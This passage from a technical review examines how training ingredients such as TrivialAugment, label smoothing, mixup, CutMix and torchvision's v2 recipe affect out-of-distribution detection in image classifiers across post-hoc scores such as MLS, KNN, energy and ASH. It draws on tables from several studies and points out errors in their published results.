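Full-spectrum gains also depend on the kind of alteration in the test. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed them under different lighting and camera settings, producing 202,000 images. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to basic colour augmentations when fine-tuning a ResNet-50 raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on the new photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the fine-tuning images with photographs from the same set-up gave higher accuracy on the new photographs, between 53.7% and 55.8%. A full-spectrum benchmark built from these photographs might therefore show less benefit from AugMix than one built from digital corruptions.

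Some of the photographs were so dark or distorted that they lost the features needed to recognise the object. This is a problem for the full-spectrum definition, which requires a detector to accept every image of a known class, even one the network misclassifies. On the ImageNet-1K version, the plain network classifies only 54.35% of the known images correctly, so it misclassifies nearly half of the images a detector must accept. DeepAugment has the highest accuracy of the six schemes, at 57.82%.

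Baek and colleagues prefer a model-specific definition, under which a detector should accept an image only if the network classifies it correctly. On their photographs, MSP did better than ASH by this standard, the reverse of the usual ranking on ImageNet. The choice of definition could also change whether an augmentation appears to help. A scheme that raised the scores of altered images without helping the network classify them would gain AUROC in a full-spectrum test but lose it under the model-specific definition.

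## Training experiments that change one ingredient at a time

The networks in the benchmark tables often differed in more than their augmentation. On ImageNet-1K, for example, the AugMix network trained for twice as many epochs as the plain one. A cleaner test is to train the same network several times under one procedure, adding a single ingredient each time.

Haipeng Xiong, Kai Xu and Angela Yao ran the broadest experiment of this kind in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They wanted to know why the newer networks in the torchvision library classify images more accurately than the older ones but are worse at detecting unknown images. The older recipe (v1) only crops, rescales and flips the training images. The newer one (v2) adds several ingredients, and four of them alter the images or the labels:

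- TrivialAugment, with one random operation per image.
- Random erasing, which blanks out a random part of an image with probability 0.1.
- Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.
- A combination of mixup (at $\alpha = 0.2$) and CutMix (at $\alpha = 1$).

The other three change the optimisation. They are longer training (200 epochs instead of 100), no weight decay on the normalisation layers, and an exponential moving average, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training.

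Xiong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, three times per recipe, and averaged the results. They scored every network with the maximum logit (MLS), which depends on the last layer, and with KNN, which depends only on the features. They did not score these networks with MSP, so we can't apply the formal definition of stacking, but the experiment does show whether an ingredient's effect depends on which part of the network the score uses.

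### ImageNet-200

The first row of the table gives the plain network's accuracy and AUROC. Each of the other rows gives the change from adding one ingredient to the v1 recipe.

| Ingredient | Accuracy | MLS, near | MLS, far | KNN, near | KNN, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.37 | 82.90 | 91.11 | 81.59 | 91.49 |
| TrivialAugment | +0.67 | −0.47 | +0.04 | −0.53 | −1.06 |
| Random erasing | +0.17 | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.35 | −1.18 |
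| Label smoothing | +0.50 | −2.16 | −3.86 | −0.22 | −0.35 |
| Mixup | +0.74 | −0.43 | −0.62 | −0.20 | −0.65 |
| CutMix | −0.07 | −4.25 | −4.86 | −1.10 | −1.68 |
| Mixup and CutMix | +0.49 | −1.42 | −2.41 | −0.61 | −1.32 |
| All four together | +0.48 | −3.72 | −4.61 | −0.35 | −1.79 |

Under MLS, label smoothing and CutMix cause most of the harm to detection. CutMix alone raises the share of wrongly ordered far-OOD pairs from 8.9% to 13.8%. Mixup without CutMix also changes the labels, but at this strength it worsens detection by no more than about half a point, much like TrivialAugment and random erasing. This qualifies Xiong and colleagues' conclusion that label-based ingredients harm detection and image-only ones hardly matter.

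Under KNN, most changes are about one point or less, and the division between the two kinds of ingredient disappears. Label smoothing lowers far-OOD detection by 3.86 points under MLS but by only 0.35 under KNN, where TrivialAugment and random erasing each lower it by more than a point. CutMix causes the largest loss of any single ingredient under both scores.

The small losses from the image-only ingredients may not be real. The plain row matches the results of OpenOOD's own networks, but when Xiong and colleagues retrained the plain recipe, they got an AUROC of 82.43% on near-OOD and 90.84% on far-OOD under MLS. Against that baseline, TrivialAugment leaves near-OOD AUROC unchanged and random erasing raises it by 0.14 points. The losses from label smoothing and CutMix shrink by less than half a point and remain large.

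Random variation between training runs is smaller than these large losses. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained five plain ResNet-18s on ImageNet-200 with OpenOOD's schedule. With softmax entropy as the score, the standard deviation across runs was 0.19 points on near-OOD and 0.25 on far-OOD. If MLS varies about as much, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of roughly 0.2 points. Chance could then explain a change of a few tenths of a point, but not a loss of two to five points.

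### The CIFAR sets

The same ingredients have quite different effects on the smaller images. Each cell below gives the near-OOD result, then the far-OOD result. The first row gives AUROC, and the other rows give changes in AUROC. "Mixup" means Mixup combined with CutMix.

| Ingredient | CIFAR-10, MLS | CIFAR-10, KNN | CIFAR-100, MLS | CIFAR-100, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.52 / 91.10 | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 80.18 / 82.40 |
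| TrivialAugment | +4.63 / +4.18 | +1.68 / +2.30 | +0.87 / +3.24 | −0.20 / +3.13 |
| Random erasing | +0.95 / +0.89 | +0.66 / +1.00 | −0.09 / +2.64 | −0.27 / +1.47 |
| Label smoothing | −5.39 / −5.05 | −0.61 / +0.16 | −0.70 / −1.23 | −1.34 / −1.16 |
| Mixup | −3.13 / −2.21 | +0.94 / +1.37 | −3.48 / −6.99 | −1.19 / +0.68 |
| All four together | −1.64 / +0.97 | +2.18 / +3.38 | −2.71 / −4.82 | −0.49 / +2.69 |

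TrivialAugment is the best single ingredient on CIFAR-10, although it did not improve MLS on ImageNet-200. It removes 37% of the wrongly ordered near-OOD pairs and 47% of the far-OOD ones. It also cuts KNN's near-OOD lead over MLS from 3.12 points to 0.17, so on CIFAR-10 augmentation and a better score partly fix the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate why the gain fails to carry over to ImageNet-200, which differs in known classes, image size and test sets.

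On CIFAR-10, mixup lowers AUROC under MLS and raises it under KNN, so whether it belongs in the recipe depends on the score used. The recipe with all four ingredients reaches 92.82% near-OOD and 96.34% far-OOD AUROC under KNN, better than any single ingredient, but under MLS it is worse than the plain network on near-OOD. The features of a network trained with mixed and smoothed labels can therefore separate known from unknown images very well even when its largest logit does not. Li and colleagues saw something similar on CIFAR-100, where KNN added most to the CutMix and RegMixup networks.

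KNN does not prevent every loss, however. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowers near-OOD AUROC by 1.34 points under KNN but only 0.70 under MLS, and mixup also lowers it under KNN. TrivialAugment's benefit on CIFAR-100 is almost entirely on far-OOD, and part of it again depends on the baseline. The retrained plain network scored 80.75% on far-OOD instead of 79.67%, which reduces TrivialAugment's gain under MLS from 3.24 points to 2.16.

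The damage from label smoothing is clearer in FPR95 than in AUROC. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, AUROC under MLS fell from 87.52% to 82.13%, while FPR95 rose from 61.32% to 93.76%, close to the 95% expected from random guessing. Under OpenOOD's convention, a detector has to reject almost 94% of the known images to catch 95% of the unknown ones, so about one unknown image in twenty scores as high as the top 6% or so of known images. TrivialAugment lowered FPR95 to 32.37%.

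Accuracy does not reliably predict these effects. On CIFAR-100, mixup raised accuracy from 77.25% to 79.69%, the largest gain of any single ingredient, but also caused the largest drop in OOD detection under MLS. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results for ImageNet-200, the six augmentation schemes ranked in the same order by accuracy and by AUROC, but those results used MSP, and only one of the schemes mixed labels.

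The published tables contain two errors that affect the mixup results. On ImageNet-200, the tables comparing repaired versions of mixup, in both the main paper and the supplement, have a "mixup" row that repeats the label-smoothing result, an average AUROC of 84.00%. The ablation results give 85.09% for mixup combined with CutMix, so the loss is 1.9 points, not 3.0. On CIFAR-10, two of the supplement's tables disagree about which results belong to mixup and which to label smoothing. A third table matches the order used above. Both ingredients lower AUROC under MLS in either order.

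### Other scores on the same networks

For ImageNet-200, Xiong and colleagues tested four scores besides MLS and KNN. Energy and NNGuide appeared earlier. GEN is computed from the softmax probabilities. ViM adds a "virtual" logit, which grows with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training features. The table averages near-OOD and far-OOD results, and "mixup" again includes CutMix.

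| Ingredient | MLS | Energy | GEN | ViM | NNGuide | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.01 | 86.68 | 87.49 | 86.98 | 87.83 | 86.54 |
| TrivialAugment | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.15 | −0.45 | −1.15 | −0.80 |
| Random erasing | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.18 | −0.42 | −1.39 | −0.77 |
| Label smoothing | −3.01 | −4.53 | −2.08 | −3.67 | −16.35 | −0.29 |
| Mixup | −1.92 | −2.62 | −1.40 | −2.46 | −9.40 | −0.97 |

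NNGuide is the best of the six scores on the plain network and by far the worst after label smoothing. Its similarity term itself contains the energy scores of nearby training images, so distorted logits affect the result twice. This may explain the large drop, but no experiment here tests it.

Among the scores that use logits or softmax probabilities, GEN declines least. KNN declines least of all under both label-based ingredients, but it started lowest. Its small lead on the smoothed network (86.26% against 85.41% for GEN) comes mainly from declining less than the others.

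Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, provide an independent check of the dependence on the score. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it under the OpenOOD protocol, with and without mixup. Mixup changed AUROC as follows:

| Score | Change with mixup |
|---|---|
| MSP | −3.61 |
| ODIN (softmax confidence with temperature scaling and a slightly altered input) | −20.95 |
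| Energy | −15.34 |
| KNN | +2.54 |

This comparison includes MSP, so the stacking definition applies. Mixup does not stack with energy, because it loses four times as much under energy as under MSP. It does stack with KNN, where its gain is positive and therefore larger than under MSP. Xiong and colleagues found the same signs on CIFAR-10, but their network lost only two or three points under MLS, far less than the loss under energy here. Differences in blending strength could explain this gap, since strength matters a great deal in the ImageNet-200 experiments.

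Choi and colleagues also proposed a classifier that mixup helps, although mixup can damage other detectors. The classifier predicts a magnitude and a direction vector, which should have length one, and treats a departure from that length as a sign of uncertainty. A blend of two classes corresponds to a direction between them, where the predicted vector is shorter. Training with mixup raised this detector's near-OOD AUROC from 82.23% to 87.90% and its far-OOD AUROC from 86.45% to 90.12%, but it still scored slightly below KNN on average.

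### How much blending and how much smoothing

If an ingredient causes a loss, more of it should usually cause a larger loss. Xiong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-200 by varying $\alpha$, since larger values make the two images' shares more equal. The figures are MLS AUROC averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD, with accuracy in brackets.

| $\alpha$ | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| No blending | 87.01 (86.37) | 87.01 (86.37) |
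| 0.2 | 86.48 (87.11) | 83.93 (86.68) |
| 1 | 84.70 (86.27) | 82.45 (86.30) |
| 10 | 81.82 (82.04) | 81.58 (85.89) |

AUROC falls at every step for both schemes. CutMix does more harm at low strength, but the two are almost level at $\alpha = 10$. Part of mixup's AUROC drop at the highest strength may come from a worse classifier, because accuracy also fell by more than four points. A worse classifier can't explain CutMix's drop at $\alpha = 0.2$, where accuracy rose slightly and AUROC still fell by three points.

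These results help explain the gap between mixup and CutMix in the single-ingredient table. The standard recipe applies mixup weakly ($\alpha = 0.2$) and CutMix more strongly ($\alpha = 1$). At equal strength, the gap is about 2.5 points instead of 4.

RegMixup, which adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss on clean images, shows the opposite trend. On ImageNet-200 its average MLS AUROC was 81.5% at $\alpha = 0.2$, 82.1% at $\alpha = 1$ and 87.0% at $\alpha = 10$, the last matching plain training. This may be because near-equal blends look clearly different from clean images, so the network can learn to give uncertain predictions on the blends alone. This fits the entropy measurements of Pinto and colleagues but doesn't explain why weak RegMixup did five points worse than weak mixup. Adding clean images to the loss should have brought the network closer to a plainly trained one.

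With strong blending, RegMixup also beat plain training under MLS on both CIFAR sets. The gains were 1.67 points near-OOD and 2.08 far-OOD on CIFAR-10, and 1.17 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. RegMixup raised accuracy on all three data sets. Label mixing can therefore improve detection with a logit score, at least when every batch also includes clean images with clean labels.

For label smoothing, the results don't follow a simple dose-response curve:

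| Share of label moved | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC, MLS | 87.01 | 84.00 | 84.54 | 84.72 | 81.30 |
| Accuracy | 86.37 | 86.87 | 86.45 | 86.51 | 75.30 |

Xiong and colleagues write that stronger label smoothing causes larger losses in detection, but AUROC is slightly higher at a smoothing of 0.50 than at 0.10. Within the normal range, nearly all of the AUROC loss has already occurred at 0.10. AUROC drops further at 0.95, but accuracy also falls by 11 points, which is unsurprising because the true class then gets only about 5.5% of the label's weight. The experiment tested no value between 0 and 0.1, so it is unclear whether a smoothing somewhat below the usual 0.1 would help.

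### Longer training and averaged weights

The ImageNet-1K tables don't show whether AugMix's gains come partly from its longer training. On ImageNet-200, doubling the epochs alone from 100 to 200 raised near-OOD AUROC by 0.10 points under MLS and 0.19 under KNN, and lowered far-OOD AUROC by 0.07 and 0.21, respectively. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points. Training length alone has almost no effect on detection in this setting.

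That weakens the case for longer training as a general explanation, but the question remains open for ImageNet-1K, where ten extra epochs improved near-OOD detection for Xu and colleagues, who used a larger network and probably a smaller weight decay.

The other two optimisation changes matter more than the summary by Xiong and colleagues suggests. Averaging the weights raised far-OOD AUROC under MLS from 91.11% to 92.83%, which removes 19% of the wrongly ordered pairs and is the largest gain of any ingredient on ImageNet-200. Under KNN it raised far-OOD AUROC by 0.72 points but lowered near-OOD AUROC by 1.06. Removing weight decay from the normalisation layers raised far-OOD AUROC by 0.71 points under MLS but lowered near-OOD AUROC by 1.37 points under KNN. Whether these ingredients look useful again depends on the score, though neither changes the images or the labels.

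### Earlier and related work on soft labels

Before the torchvision study, Lee and Cheon (2020) had already found that label smoothing hurts detection. In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, they trained a WideResNet on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different amounts of smoothing. Every amount they tried made detection worse, and larger amounts did more harm. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC dropped sharply once smoothing passed the level that gave the best calibration. Detection declined more steadily than on ImageNet-200, though the networks, data and test sets all differ.

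Lee and Cheon explained the loss by comparing label smoothing with outlier training. With $p_{\text{OOD}}$ for the network's output on an unknown image, $u$ for the uniform distribution over the classes and $w$ for a weight, the two losses are

$$\text{CE}(p, y) + w\,\text{CE}(p_{\text{OOD}}, u) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{CE}(p, y) + \varepsilon\,\text{CE}(p, u)$$

Outlier training (left) pushes the output towards $u$ on unknown images. Label smoothing (right) does the same on known images. If a network learns to give uncertain outputs for dogs as well as cars, those outputs are less useful for telling the two apart.

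Softened labels don't always have this effect, though. Lee and Cheon next tried knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from the output probabilities of a trained teacher. They first trained the teacher with Tiny ImageNet images as outliers. They trained the students only on images of known classes, yet the students detected unknown ones about as well as the teacher. On SVHN the teacher reached 94.19%, a student of the same design 94.50%, and a smaller DenseNet student 94.19%. On MNIST both students did better than the teacher, with 90.95% and 93.30% against 84.28%. These results suggest that the effect depends on how a soft label divides the remaining weight among the wrong classes. Smoothing divides it evenly for every image, while a teacher's probabilities vary from image to image.

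This account doesn't easily explain the results for mixup and CutMix. Their labels also depend on the image, since a blend of dog and cat gets weight on only those two classes, but they still lower AUROC under logit scores.

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem, how well MSP picks out images that the network has misclassified. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet from scratch and varied only the amount of label smoothing. They left out mixup and CutMix because these also change the labels. Their test set mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-Sketch, which shows the same classes as drawings. The table gives the ResNet-50's errors among the 10% of images it was most confident about.

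| Smoothing | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Here the damage does grow with every step, and it is largest on the unusual images. It also appears under MSP, so it isn't confined to scores that use the raw logits. But Xiong and colleagues point out that a network can be bad at spotting mistakes without being bad at spotting unknown classes.

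### Changing the loss instead of the data

Genç and colleagues kept the network and OpenOOD procedure fixed and varied the classification loss. They tried cross-entropy; prototype loss, which compares images with a learned centre for each class; triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes others apart; and average-precision loss, which optimises the ranking of the scores.

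The average-precision loss raised far-OOD AUROC from 90.98% to 92.34% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 80.46% to 77.68% on CIFAR-100. Triplet loss was competitive on CIFAR-10 but was nine points behind cross-entropy on ImageNet-200 near-OOD, where its accuracy was only 68%. Each network used a score suited to its loss, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the loss. Still, a training change that helped on CIFAR-10 again failed to help on a harder set of classes, as happened with TrivialAugment on ImageNet-200.

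Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varying the network, training data, training loss and dropout. They did not vary augmentation, but they too found that no score suits every network. Which scores did best correlated with the geometry of the trained features.

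## Surveys of many finished models

Many people download an image classifier instead of training one. Its training recipe usually combines several augmentations with a particular loss, optimiser and schedule, which its makers chose for accuracy. A survey of finished models can't isolate the effect of one ingredient, but it shows how well post-hoc scores work across the recipes in use. The most controlled survey, *One Model, Many Behaviors* by Gerhard Krumpl, Henning Avenhaus and Horst Possegger, scored 56 ResNet-50s with 21 post-hoc methods on eight OOD test sets.

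They adapted a collection of models that Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) had assembled for a different question in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* Every network has the same architecture and was trained only on ImageNet-1K. One is the plain baseline, 22 used augmentation, and 15 used adversarial training, in which the training images contain small pixel changes chosen to fool the network. Ten followed improved recipes such as torchvision's v2, seven learned their features by comparing images (contrastive or self-supervised learning), and one has random, frozen filters.

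Five of the eight test sets are the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of OpenOOD. Krumpl and colleagues added an "extreme" group, containing MNIST and the small grey clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and a synthetic group. The synthetic images come from *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which introduced them as unit tests that any detector ought to pass. Krumpl and colleagues retuned scores such as ReAct and ASH for each network, so a poor result on an unusual network isn't just due to settings tuned for the plain one.

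### Averages over 21 scores

The table lists some of the networks, with AUROC and FPR95 averaged over all scores and test sets. TorchVision 2 is TorchVision's v2 ResNet-50.

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix (180 epochs) | 77.63 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| AutoAugment (270 epochs) | 77.52 | 89.54 | 40.22 |
| Plain | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| RandAugment (270 epochs) | 77.65 | 88.78 | 43.16 |
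| StyleAugment | 74.68 | 88.35 | 43.92 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 88.14 | 45.87 |
| PixMix (90 epochs) | 77.43 | 88.07 | 44.60 |
| DeepAugment | 76.76 | 88.03 | 45.72 |
| PixMix (180 epochs) | 78.18 | 87.29 | 46.45 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 | 52.89 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 | 58.89 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 | 62.90 |

Only two of the 22 augmented networks, AugMix and AutoAugment, have a higher average AUROC than the plain network, while five have a better average FPR95. Most of the schemes that keep the label lower AUROC by a point or less, but mixup lowers it by about five points and CutMix by more than nine. TorchVision 2 has the highest accuracy of all 56 networks and the second-lowest AUROC. Only the most heavily adversarially trained network has a lower AUROC.

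The published standard deviations don't show whether the small differences are real, because the table has only one network per recipe and so doesn't measure variation between training runs. The plain network's standard deviation of 9.95 AUROC points, for example, measures variation across scoring methods and test sets.

Some of the adversarially trained networks give a rough idea of how much the average varies between similarly trained networks. One had a perturbation strength of zero, which amounts to ordinary training by another group, and it averaged 88.90%. Three more had perturbations so weak that they are nearly plain, and they averaged 88.50%, 88.37% and 88.86%, with no consistent trend by strength. Networks with almost the same training thus differ by up to 0.7 points. AugMix's lead of 0.65 points and AutoAugment's of 0.47 are no larger than that, so the safest reading is that both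 match the plain network on average. The losses of mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 are much larger than 0.7 points.

The averages also combine near-OOD and far-OOD results. Only two of the eight sets are near-OOD, and another two show digits or clothes. On the OpenOOD benchmark, AugMix's gain was concentrated in near-OOD, and an average like this one would mostly hide it. The survey is also not a fully independent check on OpenOOD. Its AugMix and StyleAugment networks have exactly the same accuracies as OpenOOD's (77.63% and 74.68%), so they are probably the same downloaded models evaluated with more scores. One augmented network also seems to appear twice in the survey. The entry trained first on both Stylized ImageNet and ordinary photographs, then on photographs alone, matches StyleAugment in accuracy and calibration, and in AUROC to within 0.01 points.

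### Accuracy and detection

Earlier surveys suggested that better classifiers are also better detectors. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared many pretrained networks that differed in architecture as well as training. They found Spearman correlations between accuracy and AUROC of 0.6 to 0.73 at most levels of difficulty. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.) Among the most accurate 20% of networks, however, the correlation dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43.

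Krumpl and colleagues found that, with the architecture fixed, detection improves with accuracy up to the plain network's 76.19% and then worsens. The correlation is 0.38 below that point and −0.082 above it. Over all 56 networks it is 0.04, which looks like no relation unless the points are plotted.

The value of −0.082 understates the fall. It seems to pool every combination of network, score and test set, so differences between scores and test sets outweigh those between networks. Across the published averages of the 27 networks at least as accurate as the plain one, the rank correlation is about −0.58.

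Accuracy itself is probably not what harms detection, though. The rise comes almost entirely from adversarial training, where stronger perturbations lower both accuracy and AUROC. Within the augmentation group, and within the group of improved recipes, Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation at all. Four networks with nearly equal accuracy show how little that number determines:

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
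|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 89.54 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| timm A3 (an improved recipe) | 77.45 | 79.07 |
| SupCon (contrastive learning) | 77.37 | 79.02 |

The downward slope therefore reflects the methods people use to raise accuracy above the baseline, several of which worsen detection under many scores. Calibration doesn't predict detection any better than accuracy does. The 90-epoch PixMix network has a smaller calibration error than the plain one (1.49% against 3.62%) but a lower AUROC.

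Accuracy does affect some scores directly. Krumpl and colleagues measured AUROC separately for known images that the network classified correctly and for those it got wrong. Averaged over the networks, the results were:

| Score | Correctly classified images | Misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 |

The overall AUROC is the average of the two columns, weighted by accuracy. If a scheme raises accuracy by 1.44 points, as AugMix does, and changes nothing else, MSP gains $0.0144 \times 23.02 \approx 0.33$ points because some images move from the poorly detected group to the well detected one. KNN gains 0.07 points and GRAM gains nothing. Part of an augmentation's gain under MSP can therefore come from better classification, and scores that don't depend on whether the prediction is right can't gain this way. Networks trained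 with mixup or CutMix are an exception because detection works about equally well on both groups of images under every score.

### How much depends on the pairing

Krumpl and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in AUROC comes from the choice of network, how much from the choice of score, and how much from particular pairings of the two. A small invented example shows what a pairing effect is:

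| | Score A | Score B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| Augmented network | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average | 81 | 87 | 84 |

The augmented network is one point below the overall average of 84, and score B is three points above it. If the two effects added up, the augmented network would reach 84 − 1 + 3 = 86 under score B. It reaches only 84, and the two-point shortfall is the interaction between network and score. In this example, augmentation gains two points under score A but loses six under score B, so its gain doesn't add to the gain from switching to B.

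An analysis of variance does the same calculation for all 56 networks, 21 scores and four groups of test sets, and splits the total variation into shares:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Group of test sets | 34.22% |
| Pairing of network and score | 21.05% |
| Network | 9.69% |
| Network, score and group together | 8.66% |
| Score | 7.08% |
| Pairing of score and group | 5.30% |
| Pairing of network and group | 3.39% |
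| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The pairing of network and score accounts for more of the variation in performance than the separate effects of network and score combined (16.77%), so knowing how good each is on average leaves out the largest factor in how well they work together. A training method's gain under one score is therefore weak evidence about its gain under another. If every training method helped or hurt by the same amount under every score, the pairing share would be zero.

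AugMix's growing gain under stronger scores on near-OOD and RegMixup's losses under ASH would both increase the share, so a large share doesn't mean that the combinations usually perform poorly. The share also covers all 56 networks, including the adversarial and self-supervised ones, and Krumpl and colleagues don't report it for the augmented networks alone.

Chance could account for only about 2.5 of the 21 percentage points. With more than a thousand possible pairings, some variation would end up in that row even if pairings didn't matter, but the pairing effect is 8.47 times as large as the scatter between test sets in the same group would produce. However, nobody trained the same recipe twice, so the analysis can't separate the effect of a recipe from the luck of one training run.

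The easy test sets could also have produced the result, so Krumpl and colleagues repeated the analysis four times, leaving out one group each time. The pairing share was 22.49% without the synthetic images, 19.79% without the extreme sets and 16.51% without far-OOD. Without near-OOD it rose to 33.87%. All scores do rather badly on near-OOD, so a good or bad match makes less difference there. Krumpl and colleagues didn't leave out the synthetic and extreme groups together, although the 56 networks often differ most on those groups.

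### Scores that suit plain networks and steadier ones

No score was best on every network. Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 scores on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE came first with an average rank of 5.15, followed by GRAM with 6.54, NNGuide, ASH and fDBD. Litian Liu and Yao Qin's fDBD estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. MSP was among the lower-ranked scores.

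A score with a high average rank can still fail badly on some networks. SCALE, ASH and ReAct get their best or nearly best results on the plain ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop and compare such scores. All three depend on the activation pattern of a plainly trained network, and their results vary widely when the training changes. SCALE still ranks first on average, partly because most of the 22 augmented networks were trained with augmentations that keep the label, and resemble the plain one. A survey with more networks like TorchVision 2 would probably rank it lower.

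GRAM and fDBD vary less, losing an average of 1.74 and 2.17 points across the 56 networks relative to their own results on the plain network. KNN and the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class, are also comparatively stable. Krumpl and colleagues recommend such scores for heavily regularised networks and the top methods from the standard benchmarks for plain ones. They argue that distances and feature statistics depend less on the size of particular activations, which mixup, CutMix and the v2 recipe compress.

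Being stable is different from being strong. With iNaturalist as the unknown images, Krumpl and colleagues give FPR95 for two scores on four of the networks:

| Training | MLS | ReAct | Improvement from ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.62 | 16.75 | 13.87 |
| Mixup | 57.70 | 40.46 | 17.24 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 | 12.42 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52 | 88.55 | −11.03 |

ReAct and MLS both get much worse with mixup and CutMix, but ReAct still improves on MLS by about as much as it does on the plain network. ReAct is therefore still the better choice on this test set for a user who already has a mixup network, although the plain network is better for a user who can choose. ReAct itself becomes a bad choice only on TorchVision 2. The comparison covers a single far-OOD set.

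### The two torchvision recipes

Xiong and colleagues studied that last case in more detail. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* they compared torchvision's v1 and v2 ResNet-50s on ImageNet-1K. The v2 recipe raises accuracy from 76.18% to 80.92%. Its effect on AUROC, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD, depends heavily on the score:

| Score | v1 | v2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
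| KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | −0.73 |
| GEN | 83.31 | 82.46 | −0.85 |
| MSP | 80.63 | 77.01 | −3.62 |
| MLS | 83.02 | 72.84 | −10.18 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | −20.91 |
| ViM | 82.38 | 57.01 | −25.37 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 52.88 | −29.80 |
| ASH | 83.97 | 53.53 | −30.44 |

On v2, energy and ASH are barely better than chance. NNGuide, the best score on v1, is more than 11 points worse than MSP on v2. KNN hardly changes, as in the ImageNet-200 experiments. GEN also hardly changes and is the best of the eight on v2, although it uses the softmax probabilities. The drop for ASH may be an underestimate, since Zhang and colleagues measured an average of about 87% for ASH on the v1 network, three points above the v1 value here.

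The two networks differ in all seven ingredients that Xiong and colleagues later tested one at a time, and v2 also trained for 600 epochs, compared with about 100 for v1. We therefore can't tell from this comparison alone which change hurt detection. The problem doesn't seem limited to one set of downloaded weights, though. When Xiong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200 with the full v2 recipe for 200 epochs, average AUROC fell by 5.1 points under MLS and rose by 0.1 under KNN.

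Four other convolutional architectures in torchvision also come in both versions. Under MLS, v2 lowered far-OOD AUROC on all four, by 7.9 points for MobileNetV2 and by 20.7 for WideResNet-50. Near-OOD AUROC fell by 6 to 12 points on three of them and rose by 1.9 on MobileNetV2, whose accuracy v2 improved by only 0.3 points. On RegNet, NNGuide's AUROC dropped from 87.09% to 42.82%, which is worse than guessing, while GEN's fell by less than a point.

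High accuracy doesn't have to come with such a collapse. The timm library's ResNet-50 trained with the A1 recipe has an accuracy of 80.14%. Energy reaches 81.81% on that network and NNGuide 82.95%. Both recipes push the same architecture above 80% accuracy, so the details of the regularisation matter more than whether the recipe is modern.

### Transformers

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another, now compete with convolutional networks. They usually need strong augmentation when trained on ImageNet alone. Xiong and colleagues tested two from torchvision, Swin-T and ViT-B/16. The table gives average AUROC over near-OOD and far-OOD, with the v2 ResNet-50 for comparison.

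| Score | ResNet-50 v2 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.0 | 81.5 | 79.8 |
| MLS | 72.8 | 80.2 | 75.9 |
| Energy | 52.9 | 77.3 | 70.7 |
| ASH | 53.5 | 69.9 | 65.5 |
| KNN | 79.9 | 80.5 | 82.5 |

On all three networks, MSP beats MLS, MLS beats energy, and ASH is far behind MSP, although the gaps are smaller on the transformers. Xiong and colleagues write that the trend from v1 to v2 also holds for transformers, but they list no v1 version of either transformer. The table shows only that the scores rank in the same order on transformers trained with the new recipe as on a convolutional network that the recipe demonstrably changed.

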